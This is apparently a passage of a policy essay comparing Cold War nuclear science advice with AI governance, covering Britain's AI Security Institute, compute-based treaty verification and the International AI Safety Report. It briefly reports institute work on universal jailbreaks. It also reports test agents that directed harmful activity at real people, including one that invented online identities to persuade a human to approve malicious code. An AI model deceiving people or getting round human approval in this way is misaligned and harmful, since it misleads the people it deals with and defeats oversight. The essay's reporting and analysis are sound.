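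The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed within months of being proposed. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller later disagreed for years about a nuclear test ban, but the President's Science Advisory Committee still gave Eisenhower useful advice on what seismometers could detect. AI researchers could likewise agree on whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack while disagreeing about the risk of human extinction from AI. Such agreement would help less with superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that does not yet exist.

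Another objection is that many researchers depend on the companies they would have to criticise. Former employees told a parliamentary committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Nuclear scientists had similar ties. Bethe and York had both worked on nuclear weapons, and that experience made their later criticism more credible. Some AI researchers have also made personal sacrifices to speak out, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. But a government that relies on resignations will not hear from people who stay and keep quiet. Paying researchers to work for the state is a better approach, and Britain has tried it.

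### Software that private companies own

Much of the literature that Hatz reviewed doubts that governments could verify limits on AI, because software has no fixed physical form, it changes quickly, and the same model can have both civilian and military uses. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biology, where private laboratories and research with both peaceful and military uses helped prevent governments from agreeing on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

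The usual proposal for verifying AI agreements is to inspect chips instead of software. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. But chips would be harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without repeating the training.

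A limit on computing power would also need regular revision. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power a country can use to train one model, and each year better methods halve the amount needed for the same results. After three years, a country could stay within the cap and train a model that would have required eight times the cap when the treaty was signed.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting only military computing, so that the rules would not hold back civilian research. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in general ones, and propose experiments to test this. Their plan would still require inspectors to tell military from civilian computing, which is hard if an army rents space in a commercial data centre.

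Uppsala University (2026) found that governments have signed many arms control agreements without any oversight, nearly 40% of the total, but considers these agreements fragile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, failed to stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it first appears. In the 1940s scientists who wanted to change the American nuclear programme had to persuade the government, which owned it. AI researchers can also put pressure on companies directly, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. Governments can also control technology they do not own. In 2026 the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This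 power can also hinder verification, as it did when Trump told the two companies to withhold models from the British agency.

### Britain's experts inside government

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of a new British government taskforce on AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted it to build a research team that could evaluate the most advanced models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to do this work, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Computer Weekly reported that Hogarth had recruited researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations within 11 weeks. The taskforce's director had previously run Sunak's domestic private office, so the scientists had a colleague who knew how to reach him.

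That November Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. According to the AI Safety Institute, which the taskforce had become, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that AI "poses significant risks". They also agreed to an international review of the science, but not to limits on development. The summit is weak evidence that the taskforce's research changed Sunak's mind, because he had set up the taskforce before it had any findings.

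By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, and its advisers included Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (AISI's *Fourth progress report*).

The next government put more emphasis on growth. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, prime minister since the previous summer, appointed Matt Clifford to help carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford was to report directly to Starmer, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025). Clifford had earlier helped prepare the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, and the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* named him vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Two prime ministers with different priorities used the same adviser, which suggests that the change in direction came at least partly from the politicians.

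In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better described its existing work, and it continued to test models for dangerous abilities. Six months later Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). A technical specialist now had the direct access that Killian gained in 1957. Even so, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said in January 2026 that Britain was "in a race for the future" (Kendall, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026).

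### What the institute's findings changed

The institute's clearest effect may have been on companies. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safeguards, and work with developers to strengthen those safeguards. Finding one took minutes with an earlier generation of models and several hours with a later one, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which the department called a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute can claim only some of the credit, because companies had their own reasons to fix the problem. Its staff could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

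The institute also gave ministers independent evidence of how fast AI was improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. Three months later it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models then beat that trend and completed almost all of the longest tasks in the institute's limited test suite. The institute therefore needed harder tests to measure further progress.

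These findings had little visible effect on the law at first. In May 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was still telling Parliament that the government regulated AI "at the point of use", an approach that puts most of the duty on a model's users rather than its developers.

Burnham became prime minister in July, moved the institute to the centre of government and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings. But AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). In August the institute disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. One had invented online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code. In October Narayan announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of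 control and the reporting of serious incidents. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that one new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety while Britain led the Group of 20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a letter from the institute had briefed him on the growing risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

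The letter is good evidence that the institute's scientists were heard, but Burnham had also just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI. Tom Ough, a writer at UnHerd, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". The institute probably helped him see the attack as part of a larger danger. It had given the same warning about speed in earlier reports, without a similar response.

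The institute's findings did not guarantee it access to models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all. The one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, whereas the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

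PSAC could check secret evidence itself, but the British institute has to rely on foreign companies for much of its evidence, and the American government can tell those companies to refuse. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The MPs wanted ministers to decide which risks were acceptable, the institute to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. This would let the institute's scientists keep working with companies without having to punish them.

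### Scientific bodies that rivals share

A national adviser works for one side, so rival governments may need a description of AI's dangers that neither of them wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most developed attempt to provide one. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat.

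Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. They do not recommend a policy. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to take part, but someone else has to turn the findings into a proposal, as the President's Science Advisory Committee did in 1958 with the findings of Bethe's panel on nuclear tests.

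China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the report's senior advisers. American scientists also contributed, but the published list of nominating countries does not include the United States. A Chinese official could therefore point out that China helped review the report, while an American official could more easily dismiss it. The report also becomes outdated quickly because it is published only once a year. At the rate the British institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would increase nearly sixfold before the next edition.

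The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks from the most capable models, and expect the UN panel to consider broader issues such as human rights and privacy. Countries without frontier AI companies may find a UN panel easier to trust than experts employed by the American or British government. The panel is less likely to influence Trump, who opposes global regulation of AI.

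Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, can give national advisers information they would otherwise have to guess at. In 1942 Compton feared that Germany might have a bomb within a year, but he could not ask German physicists what they were doing. Yao and his foreign colleagues can ask each other which risks worry them and which limits their governments might accept. But they may not know about secret military work, and they cannot commit their governments to anything.

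If China and the United States want a shared definition of loss of control over AI, they could ask a joint group of AI researchers to draft one. The Geneva experts of 1958 did similar technical work for a nuclear test ban, but they had too little data on underground explosions. AI researchers have far more test results to work from, though many come from models that companies will soon replace.
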